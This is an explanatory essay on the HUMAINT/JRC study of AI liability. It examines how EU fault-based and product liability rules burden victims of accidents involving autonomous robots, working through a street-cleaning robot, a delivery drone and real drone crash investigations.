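# The HUMAINT study of AI liability and the burden of proof on victims

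## What the study asked and how it chose its cases

Liability law determines who pays when one party's conduct or product harms another. The injured person normally carries the burden of proof, which means she must prove the facts her claim depends on or she gets nothing. The standard of proof, which is how sure a court must be before it accepts a fact, differs from country to country. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues examined how the burden of proof affects victims when a robot that runs on machine learning causes the harm. They worked through three invented accidents and concluded that the law should make it easier for victims to prove their claims.

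The five authors, David Fernández Llorca, Vicky Charisi, Ronan Hamon, Ignacio Sánchez and Emilia Gómez, worked at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. They released a preprint in November 2022, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the article in volume 76 in March 2023. HUMAINT (Human Behaviour and Machine Intelligence), a JRC project led by Gómez, funded the work. According to Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *HUMAINT, project led by Emilia Gómez at the JRC*, the project set out to understand how machine intelligence affects human behaviour and decisions. HUMAINT is now an established JRC team that also supplies research for EU policy on AI, according to Knowledge4Policy's *Human behaviour and machine intelligence (HUMAINT)*.

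On their presentation slides, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues also credit a collaboration with DG JUST, the Commission's justice department. The article carries a disclaimer that the views are purely the authors' own and not an official position of the Commission, but they were writing about a problem that their employer had already decided to legislate on. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), the Commission had announced in April 2021 that it would propose new liability measures in 2022.

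The HUMAINT study addresses a narrower question than its title suggests. A victim without access to the robot's records would plainly struggle, but a duty to disclose would solve that problem. The study assumes full disclosure of the technical documentation, the source code, the trained parameters, the training data, and the logs of inputs, outputs and internal states for the minutes around the accident. It examines what an expert working for the victim could then prove about fault or defect, and about the causal link to the damage. It concludes that the expert may well find a correlation, for example between a missed detection and a collision, but will have great difficulty proving that one caused the other. Even finding a correlation takes considerable work, because the expert must first understand in detail how the components work and depend on one another.

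### Three routes to compensation

A cyclist hit by a car at a junction may have three claims at once, each against a different person. The European Commission uses a traffic accident of this sort to distinguish them.

Her claim against the driver is fault-based, so she has to prove that she suffered damage, that the driver acted negligently or intentionally, and that this conduct caused the damage. Negligence means falling short of a standard of care, so she must also establish what a careful driver would have done. A few EU countries presume fault once the victim has proved the damage and the causal link. Fault-based claims can be brought against any wrongdoer, including producers, service companies and hackers, and can cover any harm that national law protects against.

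The victim may have a strict liability claim against the car's owner. She needs to show only that the risk materialised, meaning that the car was involved in the accident, and doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The usual justification is that the owner benefits from exposing the public to the risk. The risks that qualify vary by country. Cars, aircraft and nuclear plants are the standard examples, though some countries include others.

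If the brakes failed, the cyclist can claim against the manufacturer under product liability law, which at the time of the study meant the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive. She must prove damage, a defect and the causal link between them, but not fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and she need not show how the defect arose. The directive protected only natural persons and covered death, personal injury and damage of more than €500 to consumer property.

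Fernández Llorca and colleagues concentrate on fault-based and product liability, because a strict liability claim spares the victim most of the technical inquiry. In the cyclist's case, the evidence might come from familiar sources, such as a witness who saw the driver looking at a phone or a mechanic who found a worn brake line. The researchers name four features of AI systems that they expect to make such evidence scarce.

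### Four features that get in the way of proof

The study uses "lack of causality" to mean that most machine learning models learn statistical associations, not what causes what. These associations can fail when the data in operation no longer resemble the training data. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which marked the type of X-ray machine and had no medical content. Such a model can do well in the hospital that supplied the data and lose much of its accuracy when the equipment changes. Attackers can exploit the same weakness with adversarial attacks, which are small alterations to an input that people hardly notice but that change the output drastically.

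In the study, opacity means the difficulty, even for experts, of understanding how a model reached an output. It differs from secrecy because someone who has the code, the parameters and the data may still be unable to reconstruct a reason that a human could follow. Rudin gives the example of a common image-recognition tool that highlights the parts of a picture that mattered to the network but doesn't show how the network used them. For one photograph of a dog, the highlighted areas that supported the label "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as those that supported "transverse flute".

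Unpredictability is a model's tendency to give unexpected outputs on inputs that its training data did not cover well. The HUMAINT study illustrates it with a curve fitted to a handful of points. The curve may run far from the true pattern where points are missing. It may also stray between points that lie close together if the model has fitted the training examples too tightly (overfitting). Real systems have thousands of input dimensions rather than one, so gaps are unavoidable. Some models are also harder to predict because they carry an internal state from moment to moment. A robot with such a model may receive the same camera image twice, stop the first time and drive on the second. A model that does not learn after sale is still unpredictable, and a defendant can exploit this by showing that the same robot behaved correctly in an almost identical scene.

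The last feature combines self-learning and continuous learning. Self-learning means that a system finds patterns in its training data without human supervision, possibly long before anyone buys it. Continuous learning means that training goes on while the system is in operation. Two robots of the same model working in different towns could behave differently a year later. Newly learned patterns can also erase old ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. This is a problem for claimants because product liability under the 1985 directive depended on a defect that was present when the product left the producer, and negligence depends on what the defendant could foresee.

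Of the features, the HUMAINT study gives continuous learning the least weight. Safety approval certifies a particular version of a system, and a robot that changes its own behaviour soon differs from the version that was approved. Regulators of road vehicles at the United Nations had reached a preliminary consensus against allowing continuous learning. The EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, would have required a new assessment after any substantial change that the provider (the company that develops and supplies the AI system) had not determined in advance. A machine that can injure people would therefore seldom be allowed to keep learning while in use. The study makes an exception for adaptation that does not affect safety, such as a robot adjusting its manner to a particular user, and its classroom robot example depends on that exception.

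### How well the opacity claim holds up

The authors concede that transparency rules will help victims, but only to a limited extent, because of what they call the "well-known trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability, in which more accurate models are harder to understand. They cite the 2019 journal version of Rudin's paper for a separate point, that explanations of black-box models may not demonstrate causality, but do not mention that the same paper calls the trade-off a myth.

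Rudin's evidence comes mostly from structured data, which means tables whose columns each measure something meaningful. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, uses more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, a list of three if-then rules based on age, sex and number of prior offences predicted about as well. Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but maintains that designers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. The robots in the study navigate by camera and laser scanner, and Rudin's case is weakest for this kind of data. A trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is therefore a fair working assumption for these robots, although as a general claim it is wrong, or at least unproven.

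If Rudin is even partly right, though, opacity is to some extent a design choice. A victim could then argue that a provider was careless simply for using an inscrutable model when an equally good transparent one existed. The authors treat opacity as an intrinsic property of certain systems and do not consider this argument.

Rudin and the authors agree about explanations, and later work has mostly strengthened their position. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, so every simplified explanation is wrong somewhere. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) formally proved a related suspicion. They consider an investigator who knows only that a model *f* belongs to some family of functions *F*.

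1. The investigator sees the model's output for one input, *f*(*x*₀), and rules out every function in *F* that gives a different output there.
2. The investigator then receives an explanation of that output and rules out every remaining function that would have produced a different explanation.
3. The explanation counts as informative if the set left after step 2 is less complex than the set left after step 1. The measure is Rademacher complexity, roughly how well a set of functions can fit random noise.

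The popular methods fail this test for rich families of functions. Explanations based on gradients (how the output responds to tiny changes in each input) are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, and so are counterfactual explanations, which give an alternative input that would have changed the result. SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs, is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. These methods become informative if someone, usually the defendant in a lawsuit, vouches that the model is simple or smooth, or that the explanation holds for a whole region around the input. The proofs concern tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave image classification to future work, so the result applies to a robot's camera only by analogy.

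Some newer driving models produce a written reason along with the planned path, but a logged reason such as "slowing for the pedestrian" is weak evidence for a court that the pedestrian was why the car slowed. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of such a model, before and after a further round of training, on 200 driving scenes. The extra training often improved the path even where the written reason stayed the same or got worse. Training directly for faithfulness (how truly a stated reason reflects the process behind the action) raised their measure of it by 4% over one baseline and 18% over another. But they also point out that a model can write perfectly consistent reasons and compute its path some other way. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with questions about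 what in a scene caused the car's behaviour. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Across models, accuracy on these questions had no statistical relation to how well the planned paths adapted when the scene changed.

Judges also have no agreed test for telling good explanations from bad ones. *Faithfulness* has many non-equivalent definitions, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out, so opposing experts could each pick the one that suits their client.

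However, investigators can look for causes without any explanation from the model. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, took simulated crashes of a car controlled by a neural network and reran them with some of the obstacles removed. The explanation is the smallest set of obstacles that still produces the same type of crash. The method treats the network as a black box. The HUMAINT researchers doubt that an expert could trace the cleaning robot's collision to any particular input, but an investigator can do this at least in a simulator.

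The expert needs a working copy of the controller and a faithful simulation of the scene, and Elimelech and colleagues assume that only the environment varies. An exhaustive search is infeasible for complicated scenes, so they also offer a faster approximate one. The result describes the surroundings ("these two obstacles were enough"), not anyone's carelessness. That could help considerably in a product liability claim, where the victim need not explain how the defect arose. In a fault-based claim, it does not show what the provider should have done differently.

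Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, are also more hopeful than the JRC authors about full access. In their framework, an investigator who has the model's internals and training data can aim for a detailed causal report with reproducible findings, and the remaining difficulty is explaining it to a court. An investigator who has only the deployment records can reach only a probable attribution. They have not tried the framework on real investigations, and they warn that some of the most useful evidence, such as the network's internal activations at the moment of the incident, is rarely kept. Still, the JRC authors' pessimism seems better justified for explaining the cause of an accident than for finding it. They write mostly about experts who can only read about the accident, and an expert who can rerun it is in a much stronger position.

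### Choosing the cases

The authors required every accident case to meet all of their criteria, then chose the cases in discussions within a team that covered law, engineering, robotics, human cognition and social science. They did not take the cases from court files.

The technology had to be realistic, so the researchers looked for systems at technology readiness levels 5 to 7, on a scale that runs from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a system proven in use). These levels cover experimental machines that have worked in restricted but relevant settings, or in pilots under real conditions. The systems also had to have the troublesome features described above.

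The legal criteria excluded cases where victims had an easier route to compensation. The study left out damage covered by insurance, which ruled out self-driving cars because motor insurance will cover them. It also left out victims who had a contract with the provider or operator (the business or body that runs the robot), because consumer contract law might then take precedence, so the remaining victims were bystanders. The study also avoided situations where strict liability would apply directly.

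The harm had to be of a kind that every route compensates: physical injury, medically recognised psychological damage, or damage to property. The authors chose mobile robots in public or shared places so that accidents would be reasonably likely. The robots also had to be highly autonomous, because with no human at the controls there is hardly any human act to blame, and the inquiry has to turn to the AI system's behaviour.

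Three cases came out of this: a street-cleaning robot, a delivery drone and a classroom robot. The authors describe each in the same five steps:

1. the AI systems involved and the surroundings in which they operate;
2. the events that lead to the damage, and the damage;
3. the possible causes;
4. the parties who might be liable;
5. what the victim must do to obtain compensation, and where she is likely to get stuck.

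One objection is that these criteria favour hard cases. Nearly every legal filter removes a way for the victim to get compensation without working out what went wrong technically, and the autonomy requirement excludes cases where she could blame a careless employee. The study also assumes a "worst case scenario" in which the victim sues one or more providers of the AI components inside the robot, and so has to examine how a component worked and what state it was in at the time. A well-advised victim would often prefer to sue the manufacturer of the finished robot, because she would then need to prove only that the robot as a whole was unsafe and that this caused her injury. Under the 1985 directive, as the European Commission read it, she could not have brought a product liability claim against an AI software provider at all.

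The authors acknowledge much of this. They say that they wanted situations in which the victim must bear the burden of proof, and that the cases are there to illustrate the difficulties. As illustrations, the cases can show that hard claims are possible, but not how common they are. Nobody could have known that in 2022, since the Commission acknowledged in its assessment that most systems of this kind were not yet on the market and that no court cases were available.

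The authors defend their decision to set strict liability aside by arguing that an operator who is strictly liable and pays the victim will very likely seek recourse, that is, try to recover the money from the manufacturer or the providers of the AI components. To do so, the operator may have to prove fault or defect, and would then face the same difficulties of proof as a victim.

This argument about recourse is sound as a claim about the supply chain. It matters for incentives because, if recourse regularly fails, the operator bears losses that a provider caused, and the provider has less reason to be careful. But it does little for the argument about victims, since the cyclist or the parent already has the money by the time the operator seeks recourse from its supplier. The burden of proof then falls on a business that chose the robot, has a contract with the seller, and could have insisted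 in that contract on access to logs and technical help. The recourse argument could equally support making operators strictly liable in the first place and leaving the companies to dispute causation among themselves. The European Parliament asked for a version of this in 2020, for operators of high-risk AI systems, according to its *AI liability directive* page. A victim would still need another route where no strict liability rule covers the robot, or where the operator cannot pay.

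## The cleaning robot that hits a stroller

The study's first accident takes place in a pedestrianised part of a city, where a fleet of robots cleans the streets. Each robot carries cameras, laser scanners, radar, ultrasound sensors and GPS. Separate AI systems find the litter, work out the robot's position, detect obstacles, plan the route and control the movement. One employee in a remote control centre chooses the areas to clean and watches several robots at once. The technology was realistic in 2022, and Fernández-Llorca and colleagues show pictures of comparable machines from the companies Enway, Trombia and Boschung.

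A baby's guardian has parked a colourful stroller in front of an advertising banner with similar colours and patterns, and is looking at a shop window. One of the robots apparently fails to recognise the stroller as an obstacle and drives into it. The collision damages the stroller and slightly injures the baby.

### What may have gone wrong, and who would answer for it

The study lists possible causes and possible defendants separately, but most of the causes lead to a particular party.

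| Possible cause | Who would answer for it |
| --- | --- |
| The vision model took the stroller for part of the banner (a segmentation error) | Provider of the vision component; manufacturer of the robot |
| An update raised the confidence a detection needs before it counts as an obstacle | Provider of the vision component |
| The provider knew of a flaw and did not issue an update in time | Provider of the vision component |
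| The operator did not install an update that was available | Operator |
| The employee in the control centre supervised the fleet badly | Operator, as the employer |
| The control centre's interface made proper supervision difficult | Manufacturer of the robot |
| Vandals put stickers on the banner that confuse the vision model | The vandals; perhaps the provider, for a model that was too easy to fool |
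| Someone blinded, jammed or fed false signals to the sensors | The attacker; perhaps the manufacturer, for missing safeguards |
| Someone broke into the robot's control units and steered it into the stroller | The attacker; perhaps the manufacturer, for weak security |

On their slides, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues add mislabelled training data, poor lighting and bad weather to the possible causes. The Commission used the same accident in Annex 13 of its 2022 impact assessment, where it also includes training data suppliers among the possible defendants. Causes can combine. For example, the vision model may have had a flaw from the start, and the operator may have left it in place by not installing the fix. If the cause was an attack, the victim may never find the attacker, and will need to show that one of the companies should have prevented the attack.

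An example with invented numbers shows the effect of raising the threshold. An obstacle detector gives each possible obstacle a confidence score, and the software discards any that score below a threshold. Suppose the stroller scores 0.6 because it blends into the banner. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot treats it as an obstacle and goes around it. The provider then issues an update that raises the threshold to 0.7, because the robots have been avoiding obstacles that were not there and leaving patches of street dirty. The stroller still scores 0.6, but now the software discards it and the robot drives on.

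According to the study, the provider intended the update to reduce both false alarms and missed obstacles. Raising the threshold can reduce false alarms, but it cannot by itself reduce missed obstacles. If 1,000 possible obstacles scored between 0.5 and 0.7 last month, and 990 of them were shadows and leaves, the new setting would avoid 990 needless detours but miss ten real obstacles. Whether that was negligent depends on what the ten obstacles were and whether the provider checked.

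Opacity matters much less for this cause than the study's general argument suggests. An expert with both versions of the software can run the recorded images through each and see that only the newer one discards the stroller, without knowing why the network scored it at 0.6. The parties would still argue about whether the robot would have stopped in time and whether a careful provider would have released the update, but courts routinely decide such questions.

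The study also describes an update that could have fixed the segmentation error by combining the camera images with data from distance sensors, which would have detected the stroller as a solid object whatever its colours. The robot already has such sensors, so the victim could argue that a careful provider would have used them from the start. Fernández-Llorca and colleagues note that asking whether a reasonable alternative design existed is mainly an American test for defects, but they regard it as one possible way to show a defect under the broader European test.

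### What the expert can prove

The expert first looks for the list of objects that the perception system detected just before the collision, if the system kept one. If the stroller is not on the list, the expert can prove that the system failed to detect it properly, but not why. The system may never have picked out the stroller, or it may have done so and then discarded it for a low score. To tell which happened, the expert needs a record of the discarded candidates or a rerun of the software.

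The expert next examines the raw sensor data. If the camera images and laser readings look normal, the expert can probably rule out jamming and false signals. Normal images do not rule out the stickers on the banner, since a working camera would record them too, but the expert can look for them in the images.

The control log then shows that the robot kept moving forward until it hit the stroller. Together, the records suggest that the robot drove on because its perception system had missed the stroller. According to the study, this may give the victim prima facie evidence, which suffices unless the other side answers it. In many European countries, a court that accepts such evidence doesn't require the victim to prove a link in the chain of events if experience shows that the link is usually there. To answer the evidence, the defendant only has to show a genuine possibility that events took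 an unusual course, not prove what really happened.

Fernández-Llorca and colleagues suggest, as one such possibility, that the guardian had left the stroller's brake off and it rolled suddenly towards the robot. This is a poor example of a problem specific to AI, because the same question would arise if a person had been driving the cleaning machine. The robot's records also make the question easier to answer, since the expert has the sensor data for the minutes before the accident, and the cameras and laser scanner would normally show whether the stroller moved.

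The defendant may also argue that the robot is unpredictable, by showing that it would have braked in slightly different light. This argument helps somewhat against a negligence claim, because a provider whose tests all went well may not have foreseen the failure. It helps much less against a claim that the robot is defective, because people push strollers in all kinds of daylight, and a robot that avoids them only in certain light is not very safe.

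In Annex 13, the Commission gives a further reason to doubt that an expert could trace the collision to a particular input. The route planner and the low-level controllers also rely on complex AI models, so the fault may lie there and not in the vision component. In a fault-based claim, the victim has to connect the damage to something that a person or company did or failed to do, such as releasing an update without testing it. The law doesn't generally require proof of which pixels led to which command. The difficulty of tracing inputs to outputs matters when it leaves several such failures that could have caused the damage, especially failures by different defendants.

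### How a victim can lose against everyone

How convincingly a victim must prove their case depends on the country. English and American courts generally accept a fact in a civil case if it is more likely than not (a probability above 50%). Many continental European courts traditionally require the judge to be convinced, which is closer to certainty. In *Proving Causation*, Wright describes this contrast as a frequent assumption about the two legal traditions. If it holds, a victim whose account is 70% likely to be true would win in London but could lose in Paris.

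Suppose the expert has narrowed the causes of the collision to three, again with invented figures. Exactly one of them happened, and each would have been negligent:

- the provider supplied a flawed vision model (40%);
- the operator's staff knocked the camera out of line during maintenance (35%);
- the manufacturer fitted the camera at the wrong angle (25%).

The victim sues the provider, the operator and the manufacturer for negligence. One of them certainly caused the accident, but no single company is more likely than not to have caused it. Even under the English standard, she loses all three claims and receives no compensation.

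If the 40% and the 35% were two different mistakes by the provider, the provider's negligence would be 75% likely to have caused the accident. The victim could then win under the English standard without knowing which mistake caused it. The victim's chances therefore depend as much on the number of parties in the supply chain as on the number of things that can go wrong inside the robot.

Lawyers have dealt with a simpler version of this problem for decades. Two hunters fire carelessly towards a bystander, one bullet hits him, and nobody can tell whose it was. Each hunter is 50% likely to have fired it, so under the ordinary rules the bystander loses against both. *Causation in Cases of Evidential Uncertainty* (Oliphant, 2016) finds that most legal systems make an exception here. American and Canadian courts have reversed the burden of proof, so that each hunter must show that he did not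 fire the bullet, and the German Civil Code has a similar rule. English law has sometimes made each defendant pay in proportion to the risk it created.

This exception would probably not help the robot's victim. Both hunters certainly did something wrong, and the only doubt is whose wrong caused the damage. In the example with the three companies, two of them did nothing wrong. Oliphant considers the case for liability weakest when both fault and causation are uncertain, as they are for each company taken alone. The argument is much stronger from the victim's side, because somebody's negligence certainly injured the baby.

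A court could divide the damages according to the probabilities. For a loss of €10,000, the provider would pay €4,000, the operator €3,500 and the manufacturer €2,500. The victim would recover everything, but two innocent companies would always pay, and if one of the three were bankrupt she would lose its share. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, instead favours holding a single responsible operator strictly liable for high-risk systems. If that rule covered cleaning robots, the victim would not have to choose among defendants.

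### The easier claim against the manufacturer

The Commission wrote Annex 13 in close collaboration with JRC experts, and its account of the fault-based claims is nearly the same as the study's. The Commission warns that, depending on the national standard of proof, courts may dismiss every such claim because the victim cannot rule out other causes. It also considers a claim against the robot's manufacturer under the 1985 Product Liability Directive, and is much more optimistic about that one. It expects little difficulty in proving the defect, since the public is entitled to expect that a robot will not crash into a stationary stroller.

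This seriously qualifies the study's general conclusion, which covers product liability as well as fault. The baby's family has a claim they can prove without an object list or an explanation of how the neural network works. A doctor's report and evidence that the robot hit a stationary stroller, such as a witness or security camera footage, would provide most of the proof they need. The study's claim is harder to prove because it assumes that the victim sues the providers of the AI components.

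The three invented causes also lead to a different result under product liability law. If the vision model was flawed or the manufacturer fitted the camera badly, the robot was defective when it was sold, and these two causes have a combined probability of 65%. The other 35% is the probability that the operator's staff made a mistake after the sale. Under the 1985 directive, the manufacturer had to prove that the defect probably did not exist when the robot went on the market, and a 35% chance of a later mistake would not be enough. The victim's facts could therefore support a product liability claim even though they defeat all three negligence claims.

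Cost makes the difference larger. The baby's injury is slight, so the compensation would be modest, and a family would be unlikely to pay an expert to examine several AI systems to get it. The Commission's impact assessment includes an estimate that AI would raise lawyers' fees in an Austrian liability case by about €6,500 to €58,000.

The study's conclusion is still persuasive for claims based on fault. To claim against the cleaning company, for example, the victim must find out what its employee in the control centre did or failed to do, and prove that better supervision would have prevented the collision. Claims against component providers are difficult whether they are based on fault or product liability. Even if a court treats the vision software as a product, the Commission doubts that it is easy to say what safety the public is entitled to expect from software or a dataset. Proving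 causation raises the same problems as in a negligence claim.

### Where the 1985 directive fell short

The manufacturer could still escape liability in some versions of the accident, and the directive did not cover some of the family's losses. The Commission names several gaps in the annex.

The directive did not make clear whether software was a product. A company that supplied only the vision model, or only the training data, could argue that it was not a producer and that nobody could sue it under the directive. The manufacturer of the finished robot could not argue this, because a robot is plainly a product.

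Defects that arose after the sale, such as the raised threshold, were another gap. If the manufacturer sold the robot with a threshold of 0.5 and an update later raised it to 0.7, the manufacturer could argue that the robot was safe when it went on the market. It would not have this defence for a segmentation flaw present from the start, even if the operator had failed to install the fix.

A manufacturer could also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The Commission thinks this defence would probably fail here, because anyone who sends a robot into a pedestrian street can foresee that it may hit someone. The Commission is less certain about cases involving hackers. A manufacturer was not liable for damage that a third party caused entirely, but it was liable for all of the damage if a defect also contributed.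 It was unclear whether weak cybersecurity made a product defective.

The family could claim for the baby's injury but probably not for the stroller, because of the directive's €500 threshold. In a shorter version of the accident elsewhere in the impact assessment, the baby's father suffers psychological trauma from seeing the collision, which the Commission also treats as outside the directive. EU countries could limit a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, according to EUR-Lex's *Defective products*. A flaw in a widely used robot could cause many such accidents.

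A lighter burden of proof would not have closed most of these gaps, because they concern what the directive covered. A family that proved a later update caused the collision might still have had no product liability claim, and even with a perfect case against the manufacturer, it could not have recovered the cost of a €300 stroller.

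## The delivery drone and the classroom robots

The drone in the study's second accident has four rotors and carries parcels of up to 15 kg to houses in rural and suburban areas. An employee of the delivery company loads the parcel, enters the destination and can follow the flight over the mobile network. The drone finds its own route, avoids obstacles such as trees and power lines, and checks the landing spot with cameras and a laser scanner. It can land with the parcel or lower it on a wire while hovering a few metres up.

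On a cloudy, slightly windy day, the employee chooses a landing. The drone checks that the spot is clear and begins to descend. A child playing in the garden next door hears it and suddenly runs towards it. The drone does not properly abort the landing, hits the child, becomes unstable and crashes into a parked car. The child is seriously injured, and the car is considerably damaged.

Fernández-Llorca and colleagues suggest several causes. The obstacle detector may have missed the child, perhaps because of mislabelled training data about small objects on the ground. The planning or control software may have reacted too slowly, or been unable to manoeuvre the drone in the wind. The weather may have worsened during the flight without the drone detecting the change or the company recalling the drone. Attackers may have interfered with the sensors or the software. The possible defendants are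 the same as for the cleaning robot.

The drone fits the study's selection criteria poorly, because they were meant to exclude strict liability and aircraft are a standard example of it. In a country whose strict liability rule covers drones, the child's family and the car's owner would not need an inquiry into the drone's software.

### Following the child through the records

Where strict liability does not apply, the expert has to work through the drone's records in order.

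1. Did the perception system detect the child? If it kept a list of moving obstacles on the ground and he is not on it, the victim has evidence of fault or defect. A court may also presume the link to the injury.
2. If he is on the list, did the planning software respond? The expert compares the intended path before and after he appeared. If the path still led down to him, the planning software failed.
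3. If the path changed, did the drone follow it? The expert compares the target speed of each rotor with its actual speed, and checks the drone's height and the wind. This separates a control failure from a motor fault or a gust.

The study treats planning and control as one stage. According to the study, an expert with all this information might even be able to reconstruct the accident, and the reconstruction could serve as evidence of fault or defect and of the link to the damage. If the records are readable, the victim's prospects are therefore considerably better than the study's general conclusion suggests.

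The drone could also have failed to stop in time even though every component worked. Suppose the child runs at 4 metres per second, and the drone needs 1.5 seconds to notice him and stop descending. It must then detect him at least 6 metres away. The study's drone needs a landing area of only 2 square metres. A circle of that size has a radius of about 0.8 metres, which the child would cross in 0.2 seconds. A drone that watched only this circle could work as designed and still hit him. The expert would find the mistake in the specification, without having to understand the neural network.

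A similar question came up in a real accident in January 2026, when a driverless Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old who had crossed quickly between stopped cars near a school. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, and the girl reported minor injuries. Investigators had video from the car and from a school security camera. Even without a list of objects, the braking suggests that the car detected her. It remains unclear whether the car could have reacted sooner or should have been going more slowly.

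The victim of the drone could also argue that it should not have landed at all. Amazon designed its earlier MK27 drone so that it could land in customers' gardens, and enclosed its propellers to protect people and pets. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg reporting, the newer MK30 instead drops parcels from about 13 feet (4 metres). If a drone can deliver without coming within reach of a child, landing next to a garden looks like an avoidable risk.

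As with the cleaning robot, the defendant may show that the drone would have behaved correctly in slightly different conditions, in this case different weather. But this defence can also help the victim, because the provider specifies the wind and light in which the drone may fly, and the operator has to check them before launch. If the wind was within the limits, the drone was unsafe in conditions its provider had approved. If the wind was over the limits, the operator should not have launched the drone, or should have called it back when the wind rose. The argument helps the defendants most when nobody knows how strong the wind was at the landing spot.

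### When one model does everything

The case is hardest when a single end-to-end model controls the drone, turning raw sensor data directly into rotor commands. Such a model need not produce a list of obstacles or a planned path. The expert has the camera images and the rotor speeds but no readable record of anything in between. Fernández-Llorca and colleagues conclude that it may then be impossible to establish a clear causal link between any of the possible causes and the accident.

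Some driving models that researchers were testing in 2026, such as the one Foutter and colleagues studied, come close to this design. But that model still produces a planned path, which an expert can compare with what the car did. The HUMAINT study's worst case is a model that doesn't produce even a path. Outsiders can't easily tell how a commercial drone works. Amazon, for example, declined to describe the MK30's altitude-sensing system to Bloomberg.

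An expert with a working copy of the model can still test whether it responded to the child. She runs the recorded images through it, then runs them again with the child edited out. If the rotor commands are identical, the model did not respond to him. If they differ, it responded in some way, and she can assess whether the response was adequate. Elimelech and colleagues applied a similar method to simulated crashes.

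The test has limits. If the model carries an internal state from moment to moment, the expert must restore that state or replay enough of the flight to rebuild it. The edited images may also change the model's output for reasons unrelated to the child. She needs a simulator to find out whether a different command would have saved him, because the drone's camera would have captured different images as soon as the drone moved differently.

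The test also cannot distinguish a detection failure from a planning failure. The distinction matters most when different companies supplied the two components. If one company supplied the whole model, the victim does not need to know which part failed. An end-to-end model therefore makes the failure harder to investigate but makes it easier to choose a defendant, an advantage the study does not discuss.

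### What investigators found in real drone crashes

On 16 December 2024, two MK30 drones crashed within minutes of each other at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Both cut power to their propellers in mid-air, one at 217 feet and the other at 183. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's finding that the accident resulted from a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update. Bloomberg, working from NTSB documents, reported that the laser sensors gave faulty readings, so the software registered the drones as having landed and shut down the propellers.

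A person injured by such a crash would have a strong case. The expert could compare the software before and after the update. She could also point to the MK27, which had two switches on its underside that confirmed contact with the ground. A person familiar with that drone told Bloomberg that it registered a landing only if two of its three sensors detected one. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. It called Bloomberg's reporting misleading and objected to the assumption that the old system would have prevented the crashes. Amazon both made and operated the drone, so the victim would not have had to choose between manufacturer and operator.

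Bloomberg reported that the update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. A victim could win without establishing whether rain played a part, since a drone should not switch itself off 200 feet up in any weather. However, the finding does not attribute the failure to a neural network, so the case is a better test of what access to records can achieve than of the study's claims about opacity.

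A test flight at Pendleton in February 2025 was closer to the study's accident. Amazon's staff placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above an MK30 to make it descend. The MK30 detected the other drone, came down and hit the cart. It then climbed unexpectedly, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) gives the probable cause as the system's "failure to maintain clearance from an obstacle", which does little more than describe the collision. It does not state whether the MK30 had detected the cart, which is the first thing the child's expert would need to know. The investigators relied on the operator's account and did not travel to the scene, so the omission reflects their limited inquiry and doesn't show that the question was unanswerable.

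In October 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. Investigators used downloaded flight data to trace the first drone to within about 150 feet of the crane, according to NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025). The published facts again don't establish whether the drone detected the obstacle, but they contain good evidence for a negligence claim. Amazon's ground crew had scanned the area for obstructions at about 06:58 and wasn't due to scan again until around midday, but the crane went up between 07:30 and 08:00. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025) shows that the second drone set off more than seven minutes after the first one's data stopped. A victim could ask why Amazon let it leave, which can be answered without explaining a neural network.

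In July 2022, a propeller blade came off a delivery drone in Balbriggan, near Dublin, and a man mowing his lawn suffered a small cut to his head. Ireland's Air Accident Investigation Unit (AAIU) sent a broken bolt to an independent metallurgist, who found that it had failed through metal fatigue. The operator's new checklist for tightening the bolts set a minimum force but no maximum, and the operator thought its staff had overtightened them. For the history of the flight, however, AAIU's *Unmanned Aircraft, GEN 3.8 Tankardstown, Balbriggan 14 July 2022* (2024) relies mainly on the operator's technical report, an interview with the remote pilot and witnesses. The drone's cameras had sent live video to the pilot, but nobody saved it. The operator had also destroyed the other bolts in use at the time.

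Several of these investigations found a bad update or a careless procedure, so the study may be too pessimistic about what experts can prove with full access. But the investigations also strengthen its concern about access, because the company that made or flew the drone supplied much of the evidence, and a private victim has fewer means of checking it than a government agency. The Irish case also had independent physical evidence. If a neural network had caused the accident, the equivalent of the bolt would have been a copy of the software, which the company would have had.

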